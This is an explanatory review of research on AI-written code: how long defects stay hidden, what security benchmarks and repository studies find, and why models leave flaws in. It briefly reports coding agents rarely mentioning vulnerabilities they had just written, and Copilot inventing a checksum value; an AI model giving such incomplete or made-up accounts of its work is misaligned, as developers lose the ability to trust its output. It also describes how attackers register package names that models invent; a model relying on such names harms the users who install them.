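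Fuzzing had no visible effect on vulnerability lifetimes. Open-source projects began to use modern fuzzers widely around 2016. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected lifetimes to rise at first, as the fuzzers found old flaws, and then to fall. They compared memory errors in Linux, which fuzzers are good at finding, with all other types of vulnerability and saw no difference in the trend. Two of the longest-lived vulnerabilities whose origins were known, each about 13 years old, were in USB drivers that researchers had already been fuzzing for years. This is only weak evidence against fuzzing, because the kernel fuzzer syzkaller had led to more than 3,000 fixes, and the study did not count most of those bugs because they never received a CVE entry.

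### Bugs of every kind in the Linux kernel

Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, used the kernel's "Fixes:" tags, which avoids the errors of tracing bugs back to their origin. Across 125,183 pairs of a fix and the commit it names, the average bug lifetime was 2.1 years and the median 0.7 years, but 13.5% of the bugs lasted more than five years and 4.2% more than ten.

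The average is less than half of the 4.7 years that Alexopoulos and colleagues found for Linux, mainly because the two studies counted different things. Qu included bugs of every kind, and many ordinary bugs cause someone trouble soon after they are introduced. Some never reached users. *Bugs and fixes in the kernel history* (Corbet, 2022) counts 2,784 tagged fixes in version 6.0, about a quarter of which repaired bugs introduced during the same development cycle. The tags also cover only about 28% of the kernel commits that mention a fix.

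Lifetimes varied by subsystem. Bugs in drivers for CAN bus, a network used in cars and industrial machines, lasted 4.2 years on average, and those in SCTP, a little-used network protocol, lasted 4.0. Graphics bugs lasted 1.4 years. Qu attributes the difference to fewer people testing the niche protocols and to graphics code having its own fuzzing systems.

Qu also found that race conditions, which depend on the exact timing of two operations, lasted 5.1 years on average, against 2.2 years for null-pointer errors. This seems to contradict Alexopoulos and colleagues. The data include over a thousand race conditions, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. However, Qu sorted bugs by keywords in the commit messages and did not compare types within each subsystem. Race conditions may be more common in the parts of the kernel where all bugs last longer.

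One leak in the kernel's network filtering code lasted from August 2006 to August 2025. The commit that introduced it was a fix for another bug. A developer had to run a particular test in a loop for about 20 minutes to reproduce the leak.

The longest lifetime in the data is 20.7 years, for a possible buffer overflow in ethtool, which reports on network devices. A program asks for the number of statistics, then their names, then their values, and the overflow can occur if the number changes between requests. The Linux kernel's *ethtool* fix names the first commit in the kernel's git history, from April 2005, when the developers imported all the existing code at once. The bug may be older, but the git history can't show a longer lifetime.

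### Why recent code looks cleaner than it is

Grouped by the year in which the bugs were introduced, Qu's figures seem to show an enormous improvement:

| Year introduced | Found within a year | Average lifetime (years) | Bugs fixed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0% | 9.9 | 1,033 |
| 2014 | 31% | 3.9 | 3,991 |
| 2018 | 54% | 1.7 | 11,334 |
| 2022 | 69% | 0.8 | 11,090 |

Qu warns that the fall in average lifetime is partly an artefact. She collected the data in January 2026, so a bug introduced in mid-2022 appears only if somebody fixed it within three and a half years. A 2022 bug that will take ten years to find is still in the kernel and missing from the table. This omission of undiscovered defects is called right-censoring, and it affects recent code the most.

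She considers the share found within a year a fairer measure and calls its rise real progress. But the 0% for 2010 results from missing tags. Corbet traces the present form of the tag to October 2013, so a bug introduced in 2010 and fixed in 2011 would normally have no tag, and only bugs fixed years later could enter the data. Lyu and colleagues found that use of the tag kept growing until about 2019, so the 2014 figure is also too low.

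Right-censoring also affects the remaining rise, from 54% to 69% between 2018 and 2022, because the percentages are shares of the bugs found so far. Shape of Code's *Lifetime of coding mistakes in the Linux kernel* (2025), which followed 53 kernel releases, helps estimate the size of the effect. On average, 42% of the fixes made after a release came within 200 days. After that, the total number of fixes grew roughly with the cube root of time, without levelling off. On that curve, the total grows by about 30% between three and a half years, the age of the 2022 bugs in Qu's data, and seven and a half years, the age of the 2018 bugs. If Qu had counted the 2018 bugs when they were as young as the 2022 ones, she would have missed roughly a fifth of them, none of which were found within a year, and the share found within a year would have been about 65% to 70%. By this rough calculation, right-censoring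 can account for most of the apparent improvement.

Medical researchers have a standard remedy, survival analysis, which counts patients who are still alive for as long as the study has followed them. In *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades*, Przymus, Weiner and colleagues (2026) applied it to 6,464 kernel vulnerabilities and found a median of 5.4 years from introduction to fix. They counted each long-term version of the kernel separately, so the median includes the time developers took to carry fixes over to older versions. The method can account for known but unfixed vulnerabilities, but not for undiscovered ones, because researchers can't list them the way a hospital lists its patients.

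### What this means for AI-written code

Most AI-written code dates from 2025 or later, so right-censoring affects nearly all of it. Suppose, for illustration, that the time to discover a vulnerability in this code is exponentially distributed with a mean of 4 years. The share found within t years is then 1 − e^(−t/4), which is 22% after one year and 31% after eighteen months. More than two thirds of the vulnerabilities in eighteen-month-old code would still be hidden. These figures are close to those for human-written code. In Alexopoulos and colleagues' data, 20% of vulnerability lifetimes were shorter than 376 days and 30% were shorter than 562 days.

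The amount of AI-written code is also growing fast, so a typical line is newer than the date of the earliest AI-written code suggests. The next table continues the illustration with four batches of code, written half a year apart. Each batch contains 100 vulnerabilities in the steady case, while the number doubles from one batch to the next in the growing case.

| Age of batch | Share found | Steady: found / present | Growing: found / present |
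|---|---|---|---|
| 21 months | 35% | 35 / 100 | 35 / 100 |
| 15 months | 27% | 27 / 100 | 54 / 200 |
| 9 months | 17% | 17 / 100 | 68 / 400 |
| 3 months | 6% | 6 / 100 | 48 / 800 |
| All | | 85 / 400 (21%) | 205 / 1,500 (14%) |

The 205 vulnerabilities found in the growing case have an average lifetime of about five months, although the true mean is four years. We should therefore expect low counts and short lifetimes from AI-written code at this stage, whether it is good or bad. Comparing it with human-written code of the same age in similar projects removes much of this bias, but the comparison still covers only the defects that surface early.

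The four-year mean may also be wrong for AI-written code. It comes from famous C and C++ projects that security researchers examine constantly. A company's internal billing program gets far less scrutiny, and the differences between kernel subsystems suggest that its defects would last longer. But deleting code also removes its defects, so lifetimes could be shorter if developers replace AI-written code more readily than their own.

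Defects may also last longer when the code's author is gone. *Who Writes the Bugs?* (Qu, 2026) found that kernel bugs lasted 0.88 years when the person who introduced them also fixed them, and 2.59 years when somebody else did. Part of that gap must come from easy bugs that authors notice soon after writing the code. But if familiarity with the code also helps people find bugs, defects will last longer in code that no person wrote or remembers.

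Alexopoulos and colleagues assume that each vulnerability's lifetime is independent of the others. That may not hold for AI-generated code, because one model may make the same mistake in thousands of projects. The first discovery could then expose all of them in the same week, to attackers as well as maintainers.

Linux Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* reports that the number of kernel vulnerabilities per release has risen from around 500 to nearly 2,000, and attributes the increase to AI bug hunters. If searches like these reach ordinary software too, a mean of four years could greatly overestimate how long defects stay hidden.

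## Does AI-written code contain more security flaws?

In a comparison of nearly 800,000 functions, language models introduced more security flaws than people did in Python and Java, but fewer serious memory errors in C. Most of the models compared are now two or three years old. There is plenty of evidence on newer models, but most of it measures how often they write flawed code in tests or how often such flaws turn up in published software. Neither figure shows whether a person would have done better on the same work.

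### Tests of single functions

In 2021 Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot on tasks where security mistakes are common. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 40% of Copilot's answers were vulnerable. At the time, Copilot could do little more than complete a snippet, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

Veracode has run the same test on new models since 2025. The company sells tools that scan and repair code, so it benefits if people worry about AI-written code. The test, described in Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), has 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four weaknesses. In each task, the model has to complete a function from a comment that describes it. Both a secure and an insecure version would work, and the prompt does not mention security. Veracode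 then runs its own static analyser on the answer.

Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives these pass rates:

| Weakness | What goes wrong | Answers without the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | The program uses a method that attackers can break | 87% |
| SQL injection | An attacker's text becomes part of a database command | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting | An attacker's text runs as a script in another user's browser | 15% |
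| Log injection | An attacker's text creates false entries in the program's log | 12% |

The overall average was 56%, up from 55% a year earlier. Because it covers more than 100 models tested since the programme began, it would rise slowly even if new models were much better. But Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) shows that six of the 11 models in the latest round scored between 50% and 53%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 68%, though some earlier GPT-5 models had reached 70% to 72% when they reasoned at length before answering.

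The 56% average depends heavily on which weaknesses Veracode chose, so it does not measure the share of AI-written code that is secure. It would be about 85% with only cryptography and SQL injection, and under 14% with only cross-site scripting and log injection. (The four rates in the table average 49%, so the 56% must weight the tasks or models differently.) Whether code is vulnerable to cross-site scripting or log injection also depends on whether another part of the program cleans the text first, which a model completing a single function may be unable to know.

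Tools from other makers give similar results on similar tasks. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) gave four Claude models 26 Python prompts that invite known weaknesses and checked the answers with the static analysers CodeQL and Bandit. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, produced a clean first draft 54% of the time.

### Code that works and code that is safe

A static analyser can't determine whether a function does its job or whether an attacker could exploit a reported flaw. Several newer benchmarks instead run the finished program, first under ordinary functional tests and then under attack.

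SusVibes, introduced in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), is one of these. ("Vibe coding" means describing a program to an AI system and accepting the code with little or no reading.) Its 186 tasks come from commits that repaired a vulnerability in Python projects, which average 236,000 lines. For each task, the researchers went back to the version before the repair, removed the affected feature, and asked an agent to write it again from a description that left out security. One set of tests checks whether the feature works, and another checks whether the old vulnerability has come back.

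Wu and colleagues' benchmark, LSCBench, covers 150 vulnerabilities in seven languages. For each vulnerability, the agent has three separate tasks, which are to fill in a function, write a whole file, and rebuild a larger part of the program, making 450 tasks in total. Endor Labs, another security company, has run newer models on the SusVibes tasks, and Haynes (2026) reports its results from April.

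| Benchmark | Model | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes | Claude 4 Sonnet | 57% | 11.8% | 21% |
| SusVibes | Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.4% | 7.8% | 9% |
| SusVibes | GPT-5.4 | 62.6% | 17.3% | 28% |
| SusVibes | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.1% | 22.9% | 25% |
| LSCBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 28% |

The agents got much better at writing working code between Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.7. The share of working solutions that were also secure (last column) rose from about a fifth to about a quarter. Claude Fable 5 did best of the six models on LSCBench, with 25.1% of its solutions both working and secure. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* later listed 24% as the highest secure score among 21 combinations of agent and model. Endor Labs says Claude Fable 5.1 has since taken first place on both of that benchmark's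 measures. The company leaves some tasks out of the score and uses them to check for memorization, because an agent that passes them may have remembered the project's published fix.

Every SusVibes task is a feature that a human programmer once got wrong, so these figures do not show that three quarters of all AI-written features are vulnerable. The original human code would score zero on the same tasks. Wu and colleagues took 115 of their 150 vulnerabilities from public CVEs and favoured large repairs in large projects. The tests bias the results in the other direction, because they look for known vulnerabilities and may miss others in a solution that passes.

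Agents seem to do better on more ordinary work. Amplifying, which studies the choices that coding agents make, had two agents build a web application without asking them to make it secure. Over 12 sessions, the agents met about 84% of the basic security requirements. The study is very small, and a program that misses one basic requirement in six is not safe to put on the public internet, but this failure rate is much lower than those on SusVibes.

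Wu and colleagues reran four of the models after adding a sentence to each task that told the agent to make its code secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol's share of working and secure solutions rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, two other models gained 16 or 17 points, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one point. So in the main results, agents failed partly because they didn't apply what they know. Even with the reminder, though, every model failed on more than half of the tasks.

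### Why models leave flaws in

One LSCBench task comes from an application that imports archives of YAML files. YAML is a text format for structured data. The specification says that the program should parse each entry "as YAML into a mapping", and leaves the method to the agent. Two ways to do it in Java are:

```java
new Yaml().load(text)                        // unsafe
new Yaml(new SafeConstructor()).load(text)   // safe
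```

The safe and unsafe versions give the same result for an ordinary YAML file. But a YAML file can name a Java class, and the unsafe version creates an object of whatever class the file names. An attacker who uploads a suitable file may be able to run their own commands on the server. The model Kimi-K3 chose the unsafe version. Its code passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests, even though the agent had written 33 checks and repaired a fault in the handling of corrupt archives. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol chose the safe version.

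The person asking for the feature would probably not think to write down the requirement that Kimi-K3 missed. Wu and colleagues found that models do worst on requirements of this kind. Across the six models, 34% of attempts produced working, secure code when the risk was a memory error, which a programmer can often prevent by adding a check where the error would occur. The rate was 2.4% when the program had to refuse to fetch certain network addresses, and 0.7% when it had to withhold certain data. To get those right, an agent has to work out who will use the program and what they should not be able to do. A human programmer may know this from working at the company, but the vulnerabilities in the benchmark show that people miss such requirements too.

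*SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng et al., 2026) compared how GPT-5.6 Sol and a smaller, less secure Qwen model reached working solutions to the same SusVibes tasks. The Qwen model was less than half as likely to plan for the hidden security risk or test for it effectively. Wang and colleagues then trained it on examples of security planning, security testing and secure code. Its share of secure solutions rose by 11.5 percentage points on SusVibes tasks whose types of weakness had not appeared in the training. The lack of security planning and testing therefore results at least partly from what companies train models to do, and most coding benchmarks reward code that works.

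Models also learn from insecure code. Veracode argues that they reproduce whatever they have seen most often, and that public code is full of old mistakes. It suggests this is why Java's pass rate is 30%, against 63% for Python. That can't be the whole explanation, because Veracode's own example of a common bad pattern is building a database query by joining pieces of text, which permits SQL injection, yet models avoid SQL injection 83% of the time. Perhaps their training data also contains many warnings about it. LSCBench provides more direct evidence of copying. Security experts examined 20 failed attempts by each model and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced a project's original code from memory, including the vulnerability.

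An agent can also copy a flaw from the project it is working on. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 20 known memory errors in five C and C++ projects. The researchers removed the code where each error had occurred and asked agents to write the missing code. Each task had two versions, which differed only in how secure the similar code elsewhere in the project was. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code 91% of the time when the similar code was more secure, and 42% when it was less secure. The average difference for five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, was 35 percentage points. Warning the agents about existing bugs or asking for secure code reduced the difference but did not eliminate it.

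When Sun and colleagues asked three agents to review vulnerable code the agents had just written, they identified the exact bug in about 70% of cases. But they had rarely mentioned it without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 gave a warning in 12% of its final messages about vulnerable code, and GPT-6 Astra never did. When asked to explain the code, the agents attributed it in about 77% of cases to following another part of the project, which contained a similar flaw.

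The first experiment had only twenty tasks, and the effect was much weaker in a second, where the insecure code belonged to separate web applications that the agent did not need to read. In that experiment, the insecure code lowered the share of secure solutions by only 3.4 percentage points. But most work on an old program requires reading the code around the change. An agent can therefore copy a latent vulnerability that a person wrote ten years ago into several new places, and agents can later copy those new vulnerabilities too.

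### Invented package names

Most programs use packages, ready-made pieces of code that developers download from public registries. Models sometimes write code that requires a package that does not exist. Usually this does no harm, because the installation fails and the developer notices. But an attacker can find out which names models tend to invent and publish a malicious package under one of them. The next developer whose model invents that name will install the attacker's code. Code written before the attack can also be affected, if it lists the invented name as an optional package that nobody installs until after the attacker has registered it.

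### AI-written vulnerabilities in published software

The Vibe Security Radar, a project at Georgia Tech, counts publicly reported vulnerabilities that AI-written code introduced. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, the researchers collect reports from public databases and trace each repair back to the commit that introduced the flaw, much as the studies of defect lifetimes did. They then check that commit for marks left by any of about 50 AI tools. If they find one, AI agents with access to the project's history investigate whether the AI-written code caused the flaw.

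By March 2026 the project had examined more than 43,000 security advisories and confirmed 74 cases. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* reports that 14 were critical and 25 high-severity. About 18 dated from 2025, 6 from January 2026, 15 from February and 35 from March. A later version of Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, which runs to 24 March, lists 78 cases among 46,831 advisories.

Some of the cases closely resemble the failures in LSCBench. In one, Claude Code helped write a plug-in for OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers. The plug-in had a list of users allowed to send it commands, but if the owner left the list empty, it accepted commands from everyone.

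Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, estimates that the true number is five to ten times higher, or roughly 400 to 700 cases in open-source software. Copilot's inline suggestions leave no mark in a commit, and some developers remove the marks that other tools leave. OpenClaw's developers relied heavily on AI, but the researchers could confirm only about 20 cases there, even though the project had more than 300 security advisories. Many vulnerabilities never enter a public database. The method also works only when there is a repair to trace, and only 24% of the advisories in the later version had one. Some cases may be wrong, since tracing a repair back to its origin is error-prone, but the count probably misses far more cases than it wrongly includes.

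The count cannot be turned into a rate without knowing how much AI-written code was in use and having a matching count for human-written code. About 11,200 of the 46,831 advisories (24%) had a repair, and 78 is 0.7% of those. Zhao says that Claude Code alone made over 4% of public commits on GitHub in a single month of early 2026. The gap between these percentages doesn't show that AI-written code is safer. Vulnerabilities typically stay hidden for years, so most of those reported in March 2026 must have entered the code before Claude Code existed.

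The rise from 6 to 35 a month is just as hard to interpret. The amount of AI-written code was growing quickly, the code already in use was getting older, and more people were looking for flaws in it. Any of these would raise the number even if the quality of the code stayed the same. A single project can also shift a count this small, and about a quarter of the confirmed cases came from OpenClaw.

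Other researchers start with AI-written code and measure how often it has flaws. Surikov reports that Schreiber and Tippe scanned 7,703 GitHub files that developers had attributed to AI tools and found at least one detectable weakness in 12.1%. In *LLMVul*, Farhad and Dass (2026) collected 21,430 C and C++ functions from commits that carried marks of AI tools and ran three simple pattern-based scanners on each. At least two scanners flagged 7.2% of the functions, and another 12.5% drew a warning from only one. The next section covers a larger study by Liu and colleagues, which also counted security problems.

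These rates measure scanner warnings. A scanner that flags every use of a risky C function will flag some safe code, and it will miss a plug-in that grants everyone access. The rate also varied between projects. In Farhad and Dass's data, it was 20% in nature, a programming-language project, and 3.4% in Serial Studio, which supplied more than a quarter of all the functions. Another 77 of the flagged functions came from a Google repository of security research, and some of the dangerous code there may be deliberate. Neither study scanned human-written code in the same way, so 7.2% and 12.1% could be higher or lower than the rates for human-written code.

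### Do people do better on the same work?

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compares human and AI versions of the same functions, which the other studies do not. Improta and colleagues took 787,562 functions that people had published on GitHub (about 285,000 in Python, 222,000 in Java and 281,000 in C). They gave three models the short descriptions published with the functions and had each model write its own versions. They then ran the same static analyser, Semgrep, on the human and AI code.

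This design avoids several of the problems described above. People and models did the same tasks, so neither had harder work. Within each language, a rule that raises false alarms should do so for both human and AI code. Authorship is also fairly certain, because the human-written Python and Java functions come from a collection released in 2019, before AI coding assistants were in common use.

In Python and Java, the AI-written code had more security warnings than the human code, and more severe ones. In C, the human code had more of the severe warnings about memory safety. The AI-written functions had roughly half the lines and half the branches of the human versions.

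That difference in length makes the Python and Java result more striking, because the models left more flaws in less code. It makes the C result less striking, because a function that does less with memory has fewer chances to misuse it. Some of the models' short functions may also have left out part of the job. Static analysis would not reveal that, since even a function that does nothing would pass. However, the C result also fits with LSCBench, where newer models avoided memory errors more often than any other type of flaw.

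The comparison could not control for two advantages that people had. They could see the rest of the project while writing their functions, and other developers may have reviewed and repaired the code before it entered the collection. The models had only a description, often a sentence or two. Today's coding agents read the surrounding project before writing code, but Sun and colleagues' experiment suggests that this can hurt as well as help.

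The larger limitation is the age of the models. For Python and Java, Improta and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder, which few professional developers would choose now. They also ran a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 of the tasks, and about a third of its answers triggered a security warning. But they picked those tasks from the ones that caused the most trouble in the main study, so the result shows only that a much better model can still make the same kinds of mistakes, not whether people would make fewer.

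## What flaws does AI-written code leave in real projects, and do they stay?

In well-known open-source projects, about one AI-written commit in eleven introduces a problem that a static analyser can detect. Between a fifth and a quarter of those problems remain in the latest version. Most involve untidy code rather than bugs. There is no good evidence that developers have to change AI-written code sooner than human-written code, but code can also go unchanged because nobody has looked at it.

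### Problems that remain in the code

Liu and colleagues conducted the largest study of this kind, examining 302,579 commits in 6,299 GitHub projects with at least 100 stars each. Each commit carried the mark of one of five AI tools (Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin). They analyzed Python, JavaScript and TypeScript code, excluding tests and documentation.

For every commit, the researchers ran static analysers on the changed files as they were just before and just after the commit. They counted a warning as an introduced issue if it appeared only in the later version, on a line the commit had changed, and as fixed if it appeared only in the earlier version. They then looked for each introduced issue in the project's latest version. Because line numbers shift as people edit a file, they searched for the same warning next to the same few lines of code.

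Only 9.1% of the commits introduced issues, 484,366 in total. Of these, 89.3% were code smells, such as unused variables, and the rest were likely bugs and security problems. 22.7% of the issues were still present in the latest version, more than 100,000 by February 2026.

Two other widely repeated figures come from the first version of this study: that 24.2% of issues survive, and that more than 15% of each tool's commits introduce an issue. The second is hard to reconcile with that version's totals, in which 26,564 of 304,362 commits (8.7%) introduced an issue. If every tool were above 15%, the overall share would be too, unless the per-tool percentages left out some commits.

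AI-written commits fixed slightly more code smells than they introduced, but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed. The counting rules favour the AI tools, because an introduced issue counted only if it was on a changed line, while a fixed issue counted wherever it was. Deleting a function also counted as fixing every issue in it. The small net reduction in code smells could therefore be an artefact of the counting, but the net increase in security issues is probably real.

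The first version of the study also reported survival by age:

| Time since the commit | Issues still present | Surviving issues per 100 commits |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 24.8% | 40 |
| 3 to 6 months | 29.3% | 41 |
| 6 to 9 months | 17.9% | 30 |
| Over 9 months | 19.2% | 22 |

Three quarters of the issues in the youngest group were already gone. If developers kept removing issues at that pace, almost none would last nine months, yet 19.2% did. Developers seem to tidy new code in its first weeks, often while still working on the same feature, and then mostly leave it alone. But the four groups contain different commits, so the table does not follow one set of issues over time.

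The oldest group has fewer surviving issues per 100 commits than the newest (22 against 40) partly because its commits introduced fewer issues. Dividing the last column by the survival rate gives about 116 issues introduced per 100 commits in the oldest group and 161 in the newest, which accounts for slightly more than half of the gap. Liu and colleagues are therefore only partly right to take the lower number as a sign that developers gradually clear the debt.

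### Why the survival rate is hard to interpret

The study has no human comparison group because many developers use AI without leaving a mark, so Liu and colleagues did not assume that unmarked commits were human-written. The 22.7% figure could therefore be better or worse than the rate for human-written code. They cite earlier research in which code smells in human-written software also lasted a long time and developers rarely removed debt on purpose.

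One study with a comparison group is fairly reassuring about new AI-written code. In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and extracted the functions and files that the comments referred to. They matched these with code of similar length from the same project, written before its first known use of AI. The analyser CodeQL raised 10.04 alerts per thousand lines of AI-written code and 13.56 per thousand of human-written code. The rates of high-risk alerts were almost the same (0.514 and 0.52).

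This seems to conflict with the comparison of nearly 800,000 functions in the previous section, where models did worse than people in Python and Java. But the researchers there analysed whatever the models wrote, whereas developers had chosen to keep the code that Mao and colleagues found, and may have edited it first. Most of that code also came from ChatGPT, and the developers had been open about using it.

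The survival rate is also hard to interpret because the issues are concentrated in few commits. The 27,677 commits that introduced any issues introduced 17.5 each on average. Suppose one commit adds a large file with 500 warnings, and 100 other commits add one warning each. If the project later deletes the large file and nobody touches the rest, the survival rate is 100 out of 600, or 17%, even though developers haven't repaired any code.

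The study counts an issue as resolved even if the code was simply deleted or the file rewritten. An issue can also seem to disappear when someone edits the lines around it and the search can no longer match it. So 22.7% probably understates how many issues remain.

A surviving warning may also be harmless. In the first version of the study, security issues were the most likely to survive, at 41.1%, compared with 30.3% for likely bugs and 22.7% for code smells. But one of the five most common security warnings only means that a file imports Python's module for running other programs. A developer who needs that module has no reason to remove the import, so the warning stays.

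### Assumptions that can fail later

The individual cases show more clearly how a defect can stay hidden. Much of this code works under conditions its author took for granted and fails when one of them changes.

ArchiveBox is a program that saves copies of web pages. Claude Code wrote these lines to load a page's stored details:

```python
try:
    with open(json_path) as f:
        data = json.load(f)
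except:
    pass
```

The last two lines make Python ignore any error. They have no effect as long as every file is present and readable. But if a file is damaged, for instance because the disk filled up while the program was saving it, the program carries on without the details and reports no error. If a later step saves the incomplete record, the loss becomes permanent, and whoever notices it months later will have no error message to start from.

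The same lines also don't specify the file's text encoding (how letters are stored as bytes), so Python may use the computer's default. If the owner moves the archive to a computer with a different default, Python may fail to read a title with accented letters, and the `except` line will hide that error too. A developer corrected the code within hours, in a commit that responded to comments from an automated reviewer.

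A web request that Devin wrote in December 2024 has lasted much longer. It is in a tool that sends queries to the Brave search engine, and it has no time limit:

```python
requests.get(url)              # may wait indefinitely
requests.get(url, timeout=10)  # gives up after 10 seconds of silence
```

Both versions work when the search engine responds, and both produce an error at once if it refuses the connection. They differ only when it accepts the connection and then sends nothing. The first version may then wait forever, along with any part of the program that needs the result. A change in the search engine's service can cause this even if nothing in the project changes. The line was still in the latest version when Liu and colleagues checked.

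The undefined constant in Intel's camera software, described in the first section, needed no outside change to fail. Devin made a similar mistake in firecrawl, a tool for collecting web pages, where a new method passed on an undefined variable called `cache`. The method failed whenever anyone called it, and the maintainer took 42 days to fix it. How long such a fault stays hidden depends on how often people use the code. The same mistake could go unnoticed for eleven months in a function that a company runs once a year to prepare its tax return.

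In Microsoft's data-formulator, Copilot wrote a line that inserts a table name directly into a database command. This is safe if the name comes from the program's own list, but it permits SQL injection once a user can supply the name. The line stayed for several weeks, until the maintainer restructured the code.

People make all of these mistakes too. Unlike two-digit years, most of them have no known failure date, so nobody can schedule the repair. The study included these mistakes because a program can easily recognise them. Nobody knows how many assumptions that are harder to detect, like the one in the shop's order-label function, the same commits contain.

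### Problems that developers blame on AI

Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Issues*, studied problems that developers had noticed rather than those an analyser can detect. They searched GitHub for commit messages such as "fixed bug introduced by Copilot" and confirmed 230 cases among 914 candidates. In ChatGPT conversations that developers had shared, they found 453 exchanges in which the model had made a visible mistake in its code. They also interviewed 20 people who program with AI. From these sources they listed 87 types of problem.

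Code that did the wrong thing made up 38.8% of the cases. About a quarter were errors that stop a program from building or running, such as calls to functions that do not exist. Errors like these rarely stay hidden for long. The types that can do so are more common in the commits than in the conversations:

| Type of problem | Fixing commits (of 230) | ChatGPT exchanges (of 453) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable algorithm or strategy | 7 | 54 |
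| Function or attribute that does not exist | 15 | 47 |
| Missing rare cases | 13 | 25 |
| Invented or placeholder value | 9 | 5 |
| Poor robustness, mostly weak error handling | 12 | 3 |

This may be because developers try out the code during the conversation and notice at once if the whole approach is wrong. Weak error handling has no effect until an error occurs, so it gets into the project. However, the numbers are small, and the commits involved many tools while the conversations involved only ChatGPT.

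One of the invented values was a checksum, a number a program uses to confirm it has downloaded the right file. Copilot updated a script to a newer version of OpenSSL and made up the new version's checksum. The script would have downloaded the correct file and then rejected it. This failure is fairly harmless because the script stops at the first attempt and installs nothing.

A program for reading shop receipts had a more lasting problem. The developer showed ChatGPT some receipts, and ChatGPT wrote a text pattern to extract the items. Each time a receipt didn't fit, ChatGPT adjusted the pattern for that receipt, and some of these adjustments caused new errors. The final pattern relied on words appearing in particular positions and on certain fields always being present. A pattern built this way can work on every receipt the developer has, then fail when a shop changes its receipt layout.

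Tufano and colleagues could identify a cause for 186 of the problems. They attributed 116 to the model and 70 to the developer's instructions. In 43 of those 70, the developer had left out a requirement. All 20 interviewees admitted that some of their problems came from their own prompts.

This list can't show how common each problem is. A fix enters the data only if the developer noticed the fault, repaired it and blamed AI in the commit message, so the data leave out repairs that weren't attributed to AI and every defect that is still latent. The list also doesn't show that the faults are unique to AI. Eight of the 20 interviewees thought many of them resembled human mistakes, and three compared them to the work of junior developers. But 19 said that AI tools produce subtle bugs that are hard to spot by reading the code.

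### Do developers change AI-written code sooner?

If AI-written code had many hidden problems, developers might have to rewrite it soon after accepting it. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tested this idea on 648,959 lines from 2,794 pull requests in 215 open-source projects. About half of the pull requests came from coding agents and the rest from people. The study followed each line from the day it was merged until somebody changed or deleted it, or until the end of 2025. Every line had at least five months of follow-up.

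They compared the two groups with a hazard ratio. The hazard is the chance that a line nobody has changed yet will be changed on a given day, and the ratio is the hazard for agent-written lines divided by the hazard for human-written lines. If developers change 100 of every 100,000 untouched human-written lines on some day, a ratio of 0.83 means they change 83 of every 100,000 untouched agent-written lines that day. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio above 1 means that agent-written lines change sooner. This is a form of survival analysis, so it also counts lines that were still untouched when the study ended.

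The ratio was 0.83, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) of 0.75 to 0.93. By the end of 2025, developers had changed 28.0% of the agent-written lines and 34.5% of the human-written ones. The ratio was 1.01 in the first two weeks, which means there was no difference, but it was 0.65 after 90 days. This is evidence against the idea that people throw away agents' code soon after merging it.

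It is weaker evidence that agents' code lasts longer. Copilot and Codex account for the whole difference, with ratios of 0.75 and 0.69, while Devin's was 0.96. Claude Code's was 1.66 and Cursor's 1.81, but they had only 31 and 44 pull requests, so the true ratio for either could be below 1. The agents' pull requests also tended to be more recent than the human ones. When Rahman and colleagues compared code merged in the same project and the same month, the ratio for Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code combined was 0.96 (interval 0.74 to 1.24). Few projects had both kinds of code in the same month, so this check can neither confirm nor rule out a difference. All the code also predates August 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then.

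### How the counting changes the answer

The ratio of 0.83 gives every pull request the same weight, regardless of length. Rahman and colleagues explain why with an invented project of 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later. The other 99 add 10 lines each, and nobody changes them. Developers have then changed 91% of the lines, but those lines come from only 1% of the pull requests. When the researchers weighted every line equally in the real data, the ratio was 0.91 (interval 0.69 to 1.20), and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

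In November 2026 the same team published a re-analysis. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, varied the weighting, the method of following lines, the definition of a change and several other choices. This table gives the ratios for three ways of counting, in a comparison across all the projects:

| What counts once | Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code | Devin |
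|---|---|---|
| Each line | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Each pull request | 0.72 | 1.19 |
| Each block of adjacent lines | 0.83 | 1.56 |

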